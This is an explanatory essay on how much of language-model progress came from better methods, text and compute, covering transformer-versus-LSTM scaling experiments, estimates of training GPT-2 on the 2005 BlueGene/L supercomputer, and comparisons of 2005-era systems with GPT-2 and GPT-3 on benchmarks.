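Developers seem to differ a great deal in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute behind leading models grew almost 5,000-fold. Differences between developers changed the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of up to 61.

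### Controlled experiments

An experiment avoids Whitfill's problem because the researchers choose the budgets themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200).

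Most of the newer parts made little difference. A better way of marking word positions gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer function in the feed-forward network gave 1.17. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the network's numbers in a suitable range, gave the largest gain of these changes, 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

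The gains measured in separate tests also did not multiply when the parts were combined. If they had, a transformer with four older parts would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time can therefore make each part look more important than it was.

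Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. For changes they could not test, they used estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which send each token through only part of the network), 3 for better text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The four factors multiply to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

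### Why the gain grows with compute

To see whether larger budgets could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They assumed that no model could get the loss below 1.9 and fitted a formula to the rest of the loss for each design, where C is the training compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

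LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On a chart with logarithmic scales, each formula is a straight line that falls as compute increases. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that only moved the line to the left would have the same gain at every budget. The transformer's line is also steeper, so its gain grows with the budget.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, at a rate that follows from the exponents. With ten times as much compute, the part of the LSTM's loss above 1.9 falls by 14 per cent. The transformer needs only 5.3 times as much compute for the same fall (10^(0.067/0.093) = 5.3). Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore multiplies the gain by 10/5.3, or 1.9. The table starts from the measured gain of 7.9 and gives all compute in multiples of the LSTM's starting budget.

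| LSTM's compute | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 15 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 54 |

Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of up to 29 within the range they tested. Extending the lines to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77.

The transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so most improvements to the transformer since 2017 seem to have moved the line without making it much steeper.

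Earlier research on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in which transformers also improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew. But a study of translation found little difference between transformers and networks that combined a transformer with an LSTM.

### Extending the lines to 2023

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, taken from a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models. The largest models used far more; GPT-3 had already used about 24 times as much in 2020. At the assumed budget, the fitted lines give a 352-fold gain for the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer. Dividing compute between model size and text as Hoffmann advises, instead of as Kaplan does, adds a factor of 3.7. This gain also grows with compute at large budgets, because Kaplan's advice leads to models that are increasingly too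 large for their text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this second gain from Hoffmann's formula and did not train models to check it.

Changes that give the same gain at any compute budget add another factor of 2.6, roughly 1.33 from newer transformer parts times 2 from mixture-of-experts designs. That averages only about 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023.

The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the doublings in that product. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, better tokens, many small improvements or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

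The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930. Many commentaries use figures from that version, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used 6,930 in October 2026.

Even the revised total is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

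The experiments were also tiny by current standards. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule. Reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extending the line to about 100,000 times as much compute, and either line could bend over that range.

Tuning could also change the result. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but very few have tried to do the same for large LSTMs. Stochastic gradient descent, an old and simple training method, shows how much settings can matter. It used to seem unsuitable for transformers, but with recently discovered settings it needed only 1.67 times as much compute as the standard method in these experiments.

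Finally, the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably favour the transformer. But the training corrections for the LSTM went back only 32 tokens, which may have made it perform worse. The evidence that the transformer's lead grows with compute is fairly good at small scale, but the figure of 352 is little more than an informed guess.

### Progress depends on the comparison

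When a method's gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only train larger transformers, without any new ideas. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, Ho's method would show a tenfold improvement in methods during those years.

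Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gains for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but shows no yearly progress relative to an ordinary transformer because it is always twice as efficient.

This may explain how the published models could show a gain in the thousands when small experiments show one below 100. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the slopes could change over time, but these fitted almost as well as their main formula, so their data could not settle whether the slopes had changed. A later Epoch AI project, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used benchmark scores instead of perplexity, but its data also covered too narrow a range of compute budgets to test whether the gain grows.

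There is also no clean way to divide the credit between compute and design, because the transformer's gain grows with compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 352 on the fitted lines. At the low end of the range tested, where the transformer used about 10^15 FLOP, it is about 8. The rest of the gain required both the transformer and the extra compute, so no calculation can determine how much was due to each. Shapley values split such joint effects evenly, a reasonable convention that doesn't measure the separate contributions.

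With the amount of compute used in the early 2000s, the transformer would have helped much less than it does now. Training Bengio's network took about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, which is within the range of the small experiments. At that scale, a transformer would have had perhaps an eightfold gain over an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, gives a 32-fold gain in the same time.

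### Better text since 2019

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, so they could not measure how much better text contributes. In September 2026, two researchers published experiments that varied the text and the model separately. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. A recipe includes the network design, the training method and its settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a strictly filtered web collection.

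The researchers trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 FLOP each, and some with up to 10^19. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests. Perplexity would have been misleading, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training text.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer model recipe a gain of 3.7. The researchers describe the two as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark scores roughly add up. Their compute gains overlap, however. Switching from the 2019 text and recipe to those of 2025 gave a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would have multiplied to 44-fold.

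These results are consistent with the finding that the transformer was the largest improvement in method, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which had already replaced the LSTM with a transformer. The two studies roughly agree that later changes to the transformer brought modest gains, at 3.7 here and 1.33 in Gundlach's small models. The larger figure covers two more years and different changes, and it is based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

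The gain of 12.0 from text partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, and different text would have done better on a programming test. Training on the Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, led to lower scores than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mainly test the kind of knowledge found in ordinary English web pages.

Better text may also matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor pages too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until not filtering worked best.

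The experiments could underestimate the newer recipes too. Many changes to the transformer keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such a change brings almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the old recipe works well enough, but a developer may be unable to train a much larger model without it. The finding that text contributed about three times as much as recipes therefore applies to small models and may not hold for frontier models.

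Byrnes had made a similar estimate in February 2026 from a single case. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, some 600 times as much. Byrnes guessed that this factor was the product of cheaper hardware (6), better learning methods (5), more efficient software (2.5) and better text (8). In the later experiments, text also contributed more than learning methods, by a wider margin than he had guessed.

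### Disagreement about the yearly rate

Ho's best guess is now that methods and text together improve efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Byrnes estimates that, excluding the transformer and Hoffmann's correction, better learning methods improved efficiency less than tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of comparing new models with LSTMs.

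Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Ho includes better text and everything developers do after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length. Byrnes agrees that these matter but puts them in separate categories.

Ho himself finds his rate of tenfold progress a year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so the rate implies a roughly millionfold gain between them, and their designs are too similar to account for that. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better text, including text written by other models.

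Training a small model to imitate a larger one can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Estimates of efficiency that include such models can therefore understate the compute a developer would need to reach the same ability from scratch.

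Forethought puts more weight on gains that grow with compute. Using the first version of Gundlach's study, it compares a 21,400-fold total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 under the actual growth in compute with a 155-fold gain if every model had used 10^18 FLOP. In theSECOND case, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain would still have come from the transformer.

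Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs by treating it as a constant 2. It cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grew with compute.

If most gains need more compute, progress in methods would slow down when compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula

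ability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Once A exceeds T, better methods have no effect until compute catches up. But the same paper suggests that researchers developed methods of this kind because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods suited to it, so past progress is an uncertain guide to what they would have found.

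Ho also points out that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better training text explains this more easily than gains that depend on more compute do.

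## Could a 2005 supercomputer have trained a modern language model?

BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could probably have trained GPT-2 in two or three months, given the transformer architecture and suitable text. GPT-3 would have taken decades, and Grok 4 tens of thousands of years. With an LSTM instead of a transformer, even a training run the size of GPT-2's would have produced a much weaker model.

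### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The blogger dynomight divides GPT-2's training compute by BlueGene/L's speed on Linpack:

10^21 FLOP / (2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, so 10^21 FLOP is a round figure based on four estimates. A survey of training runs gives 2.5 × 10^21, but dynomight could not reconstruct its method. The second estimate is also 2.5 × 10^21, but it is for a DeepMind model of the same size that trained on 14 times as much text. An unsourced claim that OpenAI used 256 of Google's TPU chips for two days implies 8 × 10^20. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the lowest estimate, 1.9 × 10^20.

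The lowest estimate allows for about two passes over the text, although Dynomight describes it as covering only one. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so the estimate implies 21 billion tokens, about twice as many as 40 gigabytes of English usually contains.

A newer account also suggests a lower total. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, the developer of nanochat, who puts the training run at 32 TPU chips for 168 hours. That is less than half the chip-hours in the older claim. If each chip did the same work per hour, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

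BlueGene/L's speed is uncertain too, because few programs run as efficiently as Linpack. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) reports that a simulation of atoms called QBox exceeded 200 trillion FLOP/s, while a simulation of the forces between quarks reached 70.9 trillion, or 19 per cent of the machine's peak. Training a transformer consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits a supercomputer better than the quark simulation did. At 40 per cent of peak, the share Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, BlueGene/L would have run at about 147 trillion FLOP/s.

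| GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | At Linpack speed | At 40% of peak | At the quark simulation's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 days | 15 days | 31 days |
| 3.5 × 10^20 | 14 days | 28 days | 57 days |
| 8 × 10^20 | 33 days | 63 days | 131 days |
| 10^21 | 41 days | 79 days | 163 days |
| 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 days | 197 days | 408 days |

Using shorter numbers speeds up arithmetic on modern chips, but it would not have done so on Blue Gene/L. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture* (Gara, Blumrich and colleagues) gives the same peak speed for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

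### Larger models

The same division gives much longer times for later models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | At Linpack speed | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 36 years | 68 years |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 2,300 years | 4,300 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 57,000 years | 108,000 years |

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's compute. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* gives a range of 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, which would take between 1,100 and 11,000 years at Linpack speed.

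More machines would have shortened these times. Training GPT-3 in a year would have taken 68 BlueGene/Ls running at 40 per cent of peak speed. At dynomight's unsourced price of $290 million each, they would have cost about $20 billion.

### Memory and communication

BlueGene/L had plenty of memory for GPT-2, but it was spread over 65,536 nodes with 512 megabytes each. Training with 32-bit numbers needs about 16 bytes per parameter: four for the parameter, four for its latest correction and eight for two running averages that the training method keeps. GPT-2 would have needed 24 gigabytes, the memory of nearly 50 nodes, plus space for intermediate results. GPT-3 would have needed 2.8 terabytes, less than a tenth of the machine's total, so the main limit would have been training time rather than memory.

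A programmer could have put one copy of GPT-2 on each of BlueGene/L's 128 blocks of 512 nodes. Each node would have held 47 megabytes of the model, leaving over 450 megabytes for intermediate results. Each copy would have processed different passages, and the program would have averaged the copies' corrections and applied the average to every copy's parameters.

OpenAI adjusted GPT-2's parameters after roughly every 500,000 tokens. BlueGene/L would have needed about 30 seconds to process that many at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The 128 sets of corrections would have totalled 768 gigabytes. IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005) gives the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine as at least 0.7 terabytes a second. Even if all the corrections had to cross from one half to the other, the exchange would have taken only a second or two.

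Dividing one copy among 512 nodes is harder, because the nodes have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. BlueGene/L had an unusually good network for this. Each node could perform 5.6 billion operations a second and move 2.1 gigabytes a second to and from its neighbours, so it performed fewer than three operations for every byte it could move. At the network speeds that Erdil and Besiroglu give, an H100 performs about 1,100 operations for every byte it can exchange with other chips in the same machine, and 9,900 for every byte it can exchange with other machines.

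That comparison is too favorable to BlueGene/L, because a single H100 can hold all of GPT-2 and so needs far fewer exchanges. Messages between distant BlueGene/L nodes also had to pass through other nodes and compete for the same connections. Still, the network would probably have slowed training, not prevented it.

Hardware failures would also have been manageable. Programs on BlueGene/L regularly saved their progress, and Gara and colleagues explain that a job could restart from its last saved state on blocks without the broken node.

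### GPT-2's text in 2005

A reader of dynomight's post doubts that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text in 2005. Nobody could have used OpenAI's method, which was to collect pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, because Reddit opened only in June 2005.

Finding enough text by other means would have been easy. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million documents, and the group at Waseda University had crawled over a thousand times as many pages by October 2005. Links from Wikipedia or a hand-edited web directory could have replaced Reddit's votes as a rough guide to quality.

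The English collections published by 2005 might have been enough without a crawl. A budget of 10^21 FLOP can train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 111 billion tokens, which is 25 passes over the 4.5 billion tokens in those collections or 12 passes over GPT-2's roughly 9 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text implies that this training would have been equivalent to using about 60 billion new tokens with the older collections and about 80 billion with GPT-2's data. But the older collections were narrower, so a model trained on them would have learned less about everyday life.

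### The effect of the method

According to the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small experiments, an LSTM trained with 10^21 FLOP would only match a transformer trained with about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-2's compute. An LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match GPT-2, which would take BlueGene/L about 150 years at its Linpack speed. These figures are rough because they extend the lines far beyond the experiments.

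Later methods reduce the compute needed. According to nanochat's documentation, training a model of GPT-2's ability takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP. This is plausible, because Willison reports a training time of 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which would be 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP at 40 per cent of their peak speed. BlueGene/L could have done 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 40 hours at its Linpack speed, or in about three days at 40 per cent of its peak. Some of the reduction comes from better training text, which a team in 2005 would also have had to find or write.

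### A model of 10^26 FLOP on older hardware

MIT FutureTech estimated the cost of a much larger training run on hardware from three periods. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation it used to train Claude Opus, so the group assumed 10^26 FLOP. The table gives the group's other assumptions and the final costs in 2026 dollars.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
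| Peak speed | 500 FLOP/s | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Share of peak achieved | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Hardware price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 an hour to rent |
| Electricity | 150 kW at 2 cents per kWh | 8,200 kW at 6 cents per kWh | included in the rent |
| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

ENIAC was an early electronic computer built for the US Army. Doing the whole training run on ENIACs would take about 700 trillion of them running nonstop for nine years. They would cost 70 million times the world's current annual economic output.

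The 2012 figure spreads the price of 67 Titans over seven years. To train the model in 100 days, a developer would have needed about 1,700 Titans, costing more than $160 billion to buy, and would then have had to find other uses for them. The group guessed the share of peak speed and checked the guess by asking two chatbots, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5.

MIT FutureTech also compares the growth in hardware efficiency with the growth in investment, but its figures are inconsistent. It says costs fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, while its own prices imply a fall of about 750 billion-fold. The group concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment in that period. With the corrected figure, efficiency grew less than twice as much as investment.

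The growth rates for investment are doubtful too. The group assumes that investment has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2012. At that rate, starting from the $600 of graphics cards used for AlexNet, a training run would cost over $400 billion in 2026. The rate therefore seems to measure growth in computation, which already includes gains from better hardware. The conclusion that nobody in 1946 could have paid for such a model still holds.

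Erdil and Besiroglu used a simulator to estimate the largest training run that the graphics cards of 2012 could have supported in three months before efficiency dropped too far. The result was the run described earlier, of 10^26 FLOP on 16 million GTX 580 cards. It divided the cards into 1,024 groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. Within each group, 32 sets of 512 cards handled successive layers, and the cards in each set shared the arithmetic for each of its layers.

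The simulation assumes ideal conditions, and some of its inputs are guesses. For example, it assumes a card can reach 85 per cent of its peak speed and that a message takes five millionths of a second even between separate machines. At the GTX 580's rated 244 watts each, the 16 million cards would draw about four gigawatts, roughly four times as much as the largest AI data centres today.

### Why nobody tried

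One explanation is that computing was too expensive for the experiments needed to discover what would work. If dynomight's price for BlueGene/L is spread over three years, 79 days on the machine would have cost about $21 million. A language researcher could not have spent that much on an idea that might fail, although a government could have paid it for a model it knew would succeed.

Even small experiments would have been hard to run in 2005, because they would have needed a large part of BlueGene/L, then the world's fastest computer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done them in about three days at 40 per cent of its peak speed. In 2017, Vaswani's team ran them on one machine with eight graphics chips. The chips had a combined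 peak speed of 85 trillion FLOP/s, almost a quarter of BlueGene/L's.

MIT FutureTech thinks researchers would have found the missing ideas sooner if computing had been cheaper, because good results show which directions are promising and attract people and money. The group cites Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

But many useful methods took little computation to develop. Barnett examined 36 methods used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more computation to develop than training GPT-2 did, and a quarter took almost none. These figures leave out failed experiments, and the researchers already knew that large language models were worth improving. Finding the same methods in 2005 would therefore probably have taken more computation.

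Hardware also can't fully explain the delay after 2012. At the speed MIT FutureTech assumes, Titan could have done all the arithmetic needed to train GPT-2 in 41 hours, yet GPT-2 appeared only in 2019. Few language researchers could use Titan, but by then a large company or a government could easily have afforded the run.

Dynomight puts more weight on uncertainty about the result. When the United States decided in 1961 to land people on the Moon, engineers understood the physics and knew what they had to build. Language researchers in 2000 didn't know how to make their models much better, what it would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. They had little reason to risk millions of dollars on one training run.

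Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has lost its technology and rebuilt it to the level of 2005. Its people remember only that 10^21 FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to train a useful text generator. Dynomight thinks they would build one earlier than we did, though he calls this debatable. The example shows the value of knowing that something is possible, but it can't show how long finding a working method would take.

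Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people in 2020 still thought it absurd and wasteful to train GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2, for only moderate gains on benchmarks.

Google did spend heavily on scale for its 2007 n-gram models, but it had a working translation system to improve, so it did not need to bet on an unknown result. Others had little reason to expect a breakthrough from larger models, because the gains from more web text were shrinking.

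Google's experience supports the remaining explanation, that researchers lacked the methods. Dynomight lists the transformer, the Adam training method, layer normalization, modern tokenizers and better schedules for reducing the size of training steps among the missing methods. A team that took over BlueGene/L for two months to train an LSTM might have produced a model too weak to persuade anyone to pay for a larger one.

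A commenter in the online discussion *Implementing old methods more vigorously* replies that AlexNet's main components (convolutions, backpropagation and a simple activation function) already existed, and that more computing made them work much better. The commenter accepts that new algorithms matter too. But AlexNet recognised images, and language models did not make a comparable leap until after the transformer appeared.

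For a model of GPT-2's size, the missing methods and the uncertain reward seem to have been larger obstacles than the cost of the final run. For GPT-3 and anything larger, no known method could have overcome the limits of 2005 hardware. The calculations can't separate these causes completely, because they include only the cost of one successful run with a finished method, not the years of experiments needed to find that method. Cheaper computing would have made those experiments easier, and an early success would have given people a reason to pay for more computing.

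## Comparing what systems of the two periods can do

Few tests have scores from both periods. On the four in the table, GPT-3 beat the older methods, though its margins on word analogies and French translation were modest. The greater change is that GPT-3 took all four tests, while each older system could take only one.

| Test | Older method | GPT-3 (2020) | Where the test stands |
|---|---|---|---|
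| SAT analogies (guessing: 20%) | 56.4% (2005) | 65.2% | Dropped from the SAT in 2005 |
| Recognising Textual Entailment (guessing: 50%) | 58.6% (2005) | 69.0%, on a later version | Near its ceiling since 2020 |
| Perplexity on Wall Street Journal text (lower is better) | 109, from three-word counts | 20.5, on the Penn Treebank | Useful mainly for comparing old models with new |
| French to English (BLEU) | 35.0 (2014) | 39.2 | Few serious competitors even in 2020 |

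All these scores date from before 2025, so they are not a guide to current models. GPT-3's prompt included solved examples for every test except perplexity.

### Word analogies

An SAT analogy question gives two words, such as "quart" and "volume", and asks which of five other pairs has the same relation. The answer here is "mile" and "distance".

*Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (Turney, 2005) describes a program for such questions. For each pair of words, it searched 50 billion words from US academic websites for short phrases containing both. It turned the words in between into patterns, such as "X of Y", and counted how often the pair occurred in each of the 4,000 most common patterns, in either order. An automatically built thesaurus supplied synonyms so the program could also count similar pairs. Singular value decomposition, a mathematical technique, then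 compressed each pair's 8,000 counts into 300 numbers.

The program picked the answer whose numbers were most similar to those of the original pair. In the example, the pair "mile" and "distance" had a similarity of 0.68 to the original pair, and the next best, "friction" and "heat", had 0.43. The program answered 210 of 374 questions correctly and skipped four. With credit for guessing on those four, it scored 56.4 per cent, about the same as the 57 per cent average of college-bound students. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* lists earlier programs that scored 43 and 47 per cent, and another that combined 13 modules.

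OpenAI gave GPT-3 the same 374 questions. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 53.7 per cent, nine fewer correct answers than Turney's program, a gap that chance could explain. With solved examples, it scored 65.2 per cent, 34 more correct answers than the program.

Turney's program could also classify expressions such as "laser printer" by the relation between the two words, but it could not translate a sentence or answer a question about a story. A shortage of text did not cause these limits. The program had 50 billion words, or about 67 billion tokens, which is 15 times as many as in the published English collections of 2005 and over a fifth of GPT-3's training text, but it used them only to count short phrases.

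The College Board had already announced that analogies would leave the SAT in 2005, according to *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*.

### Textual entailment

A text entails a statement if a reader would normally infer the statement from it. For example, a report that someone visited Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot makes cars. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes a contest in which PASCAL, a European research network, tested how well systems could judge entailment. Entrants could tune their systems on 567 pairs of texts before judging 800 new pairs, half of them true entailments.

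Sixteen groups entered systems, many of them built from several components. Some measured how many words the two texts shared or looked up related words in WordNet, a hand-made database. Others compared grammatical structures, and five used programs that prove logical statements. The best systems that judged every pair were right 58.6 per cent of the time. A simple program outside the contest, which measured only shared words, reached 56.8 per cent and beat most of the elaborate entries.

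Participants who judged some of the pairs themselves agreed with the official answers 91 to 96 per cent of the time. Agreement would have been a little lower on the original set, because the organisers had removed about a third of the pairs, including all those on which two judges disagreed.

GPT-3 was tested on a later version of the test, which combines questions from several years of the contest, so its score of 69.0 per cent is not exactly comparable. Only the largest GPT-3 model did clearly better than guessing. BERT-Large, a Google model with about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 71.7 per cent after further training on examples of the task. The best specially trained model of 2020 scored 92.5 per cent. That is within the range of human agreement in 2005, so the test can measure little further progress.

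### Newspaper text and translation

The perplexity of 109 in the table is for Jurafsky and Martin's three-word model of the Wall Street Journal. GPT-3's figure is from the Penn Treebank test, which uses different passages from the same newspaper and a different vocabulary, so the comparison is rough.

Later scores on the Penn Treebank itself are easier to compare. Before GPT-2, the record was 46.5, set by a model trained on the roughly one million words that come with the test. GPT-2 reached 35.8 without training on them, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. This result depended on the model's size. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, scored 65.9, far worse than the earlier record, and one with 345 million scored 47.3, about the same as the record. GPT-3 later reached 20.5.

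The older method's translation score of 35.0 comes from a 2014 University of Edinburgh system that worked much like Google's 2007 system. GPT-3 scored 21.2 with only an instruction and 39.2 with 64 example translations in the prompt. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, doubted that 35.0 was the true record, because few strong teams seemed to have attempted this test.

But in the other direction, from English into French, GPT-3 scored 32.6, 13 points below the best specialised system. About 93 per cent of the words in its training text were English, so it was much better at writing English than French.

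### GPT-2's results without task-specific training

Before GPT-2, developers normally collected labelled examples of one task and trained a system on them. Radford and colleagues called these systems "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists". Researchers had already tried to train one model on many tasks, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and a training goal. Since a system typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, a general system might, by analogy, need hundreds or thousands of tasks, far more than anyone could prepare by hand.

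Radford and colleagues avoided this work by treating the description of a task as more text. A specialised translator estimates P(output | input), the probability of a translation given the original sentence. A general system has to estimate

P(output | input, task)

and a few words can specify the task. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. To get a translation, they gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout.

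Most of the results were poor by the standards of specialised systems. GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of shared wording with human summaries, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Without the "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.0, so the hint changed what the model wrote. GPT-2 answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50 per cent for systems that could search documents. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* but wrongly gave California as the largest US state.

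GPT-2 did better at reading comprehension. It scored 55 on CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, where people score about 89. This matched or beat three of four systems trained on over 127,000 examples. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used simple shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the text.

These scores mattered because a single training run produced all of them and because larger models scored higher. In February 2019, OpenAI predicted that more compute and text would raise the scores further. It tested that prediction in 2020 with GPT-3, which used at least a hundred times as much training compute as the earlier model.

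| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Best other system in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about a text (CoQA) | 55 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd) | 70.7% | 88.6% | 90.1% |

Some of the improvement came from better prompts. GPT-3 answered 14.6 per cent of the factual questions when given only an instruction, half as many as when given examples. Still, every score rose substantially within about 15 months, and nobody had worked on the five tasks separately. Progress in the early 2000s was different, because a better analogy program did not improve translation.

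### Sharing the cost of training

Developers built each of the older systems for one test, whereas each test was just one of thousands of tasks that GPT-3 could attempt. The result of an efficiency comparison therefore depends on how much of GPT-3's training compute is assigned to each task.

Suppose a specialised system requires 4 × 10^19 FLOP, Barnett's estimate for the experiments behind the original translation transformer. The table shows GPT-3's training compute divided equally among different numbers of tasks, on the assumption that each task would otherwise need its own specialised system.

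| Tasks that share the training | GPT-3's cost per task (FLOP) | Specialised system's cost per task (FLOP) | GPT-3's cost relative to the specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^19 | 7,850 times |
| 100 | 3.14 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^19 | 79 times |
| 10,000 | 3.14 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.8 times |

A specialised system is the better choice for someone who needs only one translator. Above 7,850 tasks, training GPT-3 takes less compute than training a separate system for each task. Translating between every pair of 90 languages would exceed that number, since it involves 90 × 89 = 8,010 directions.

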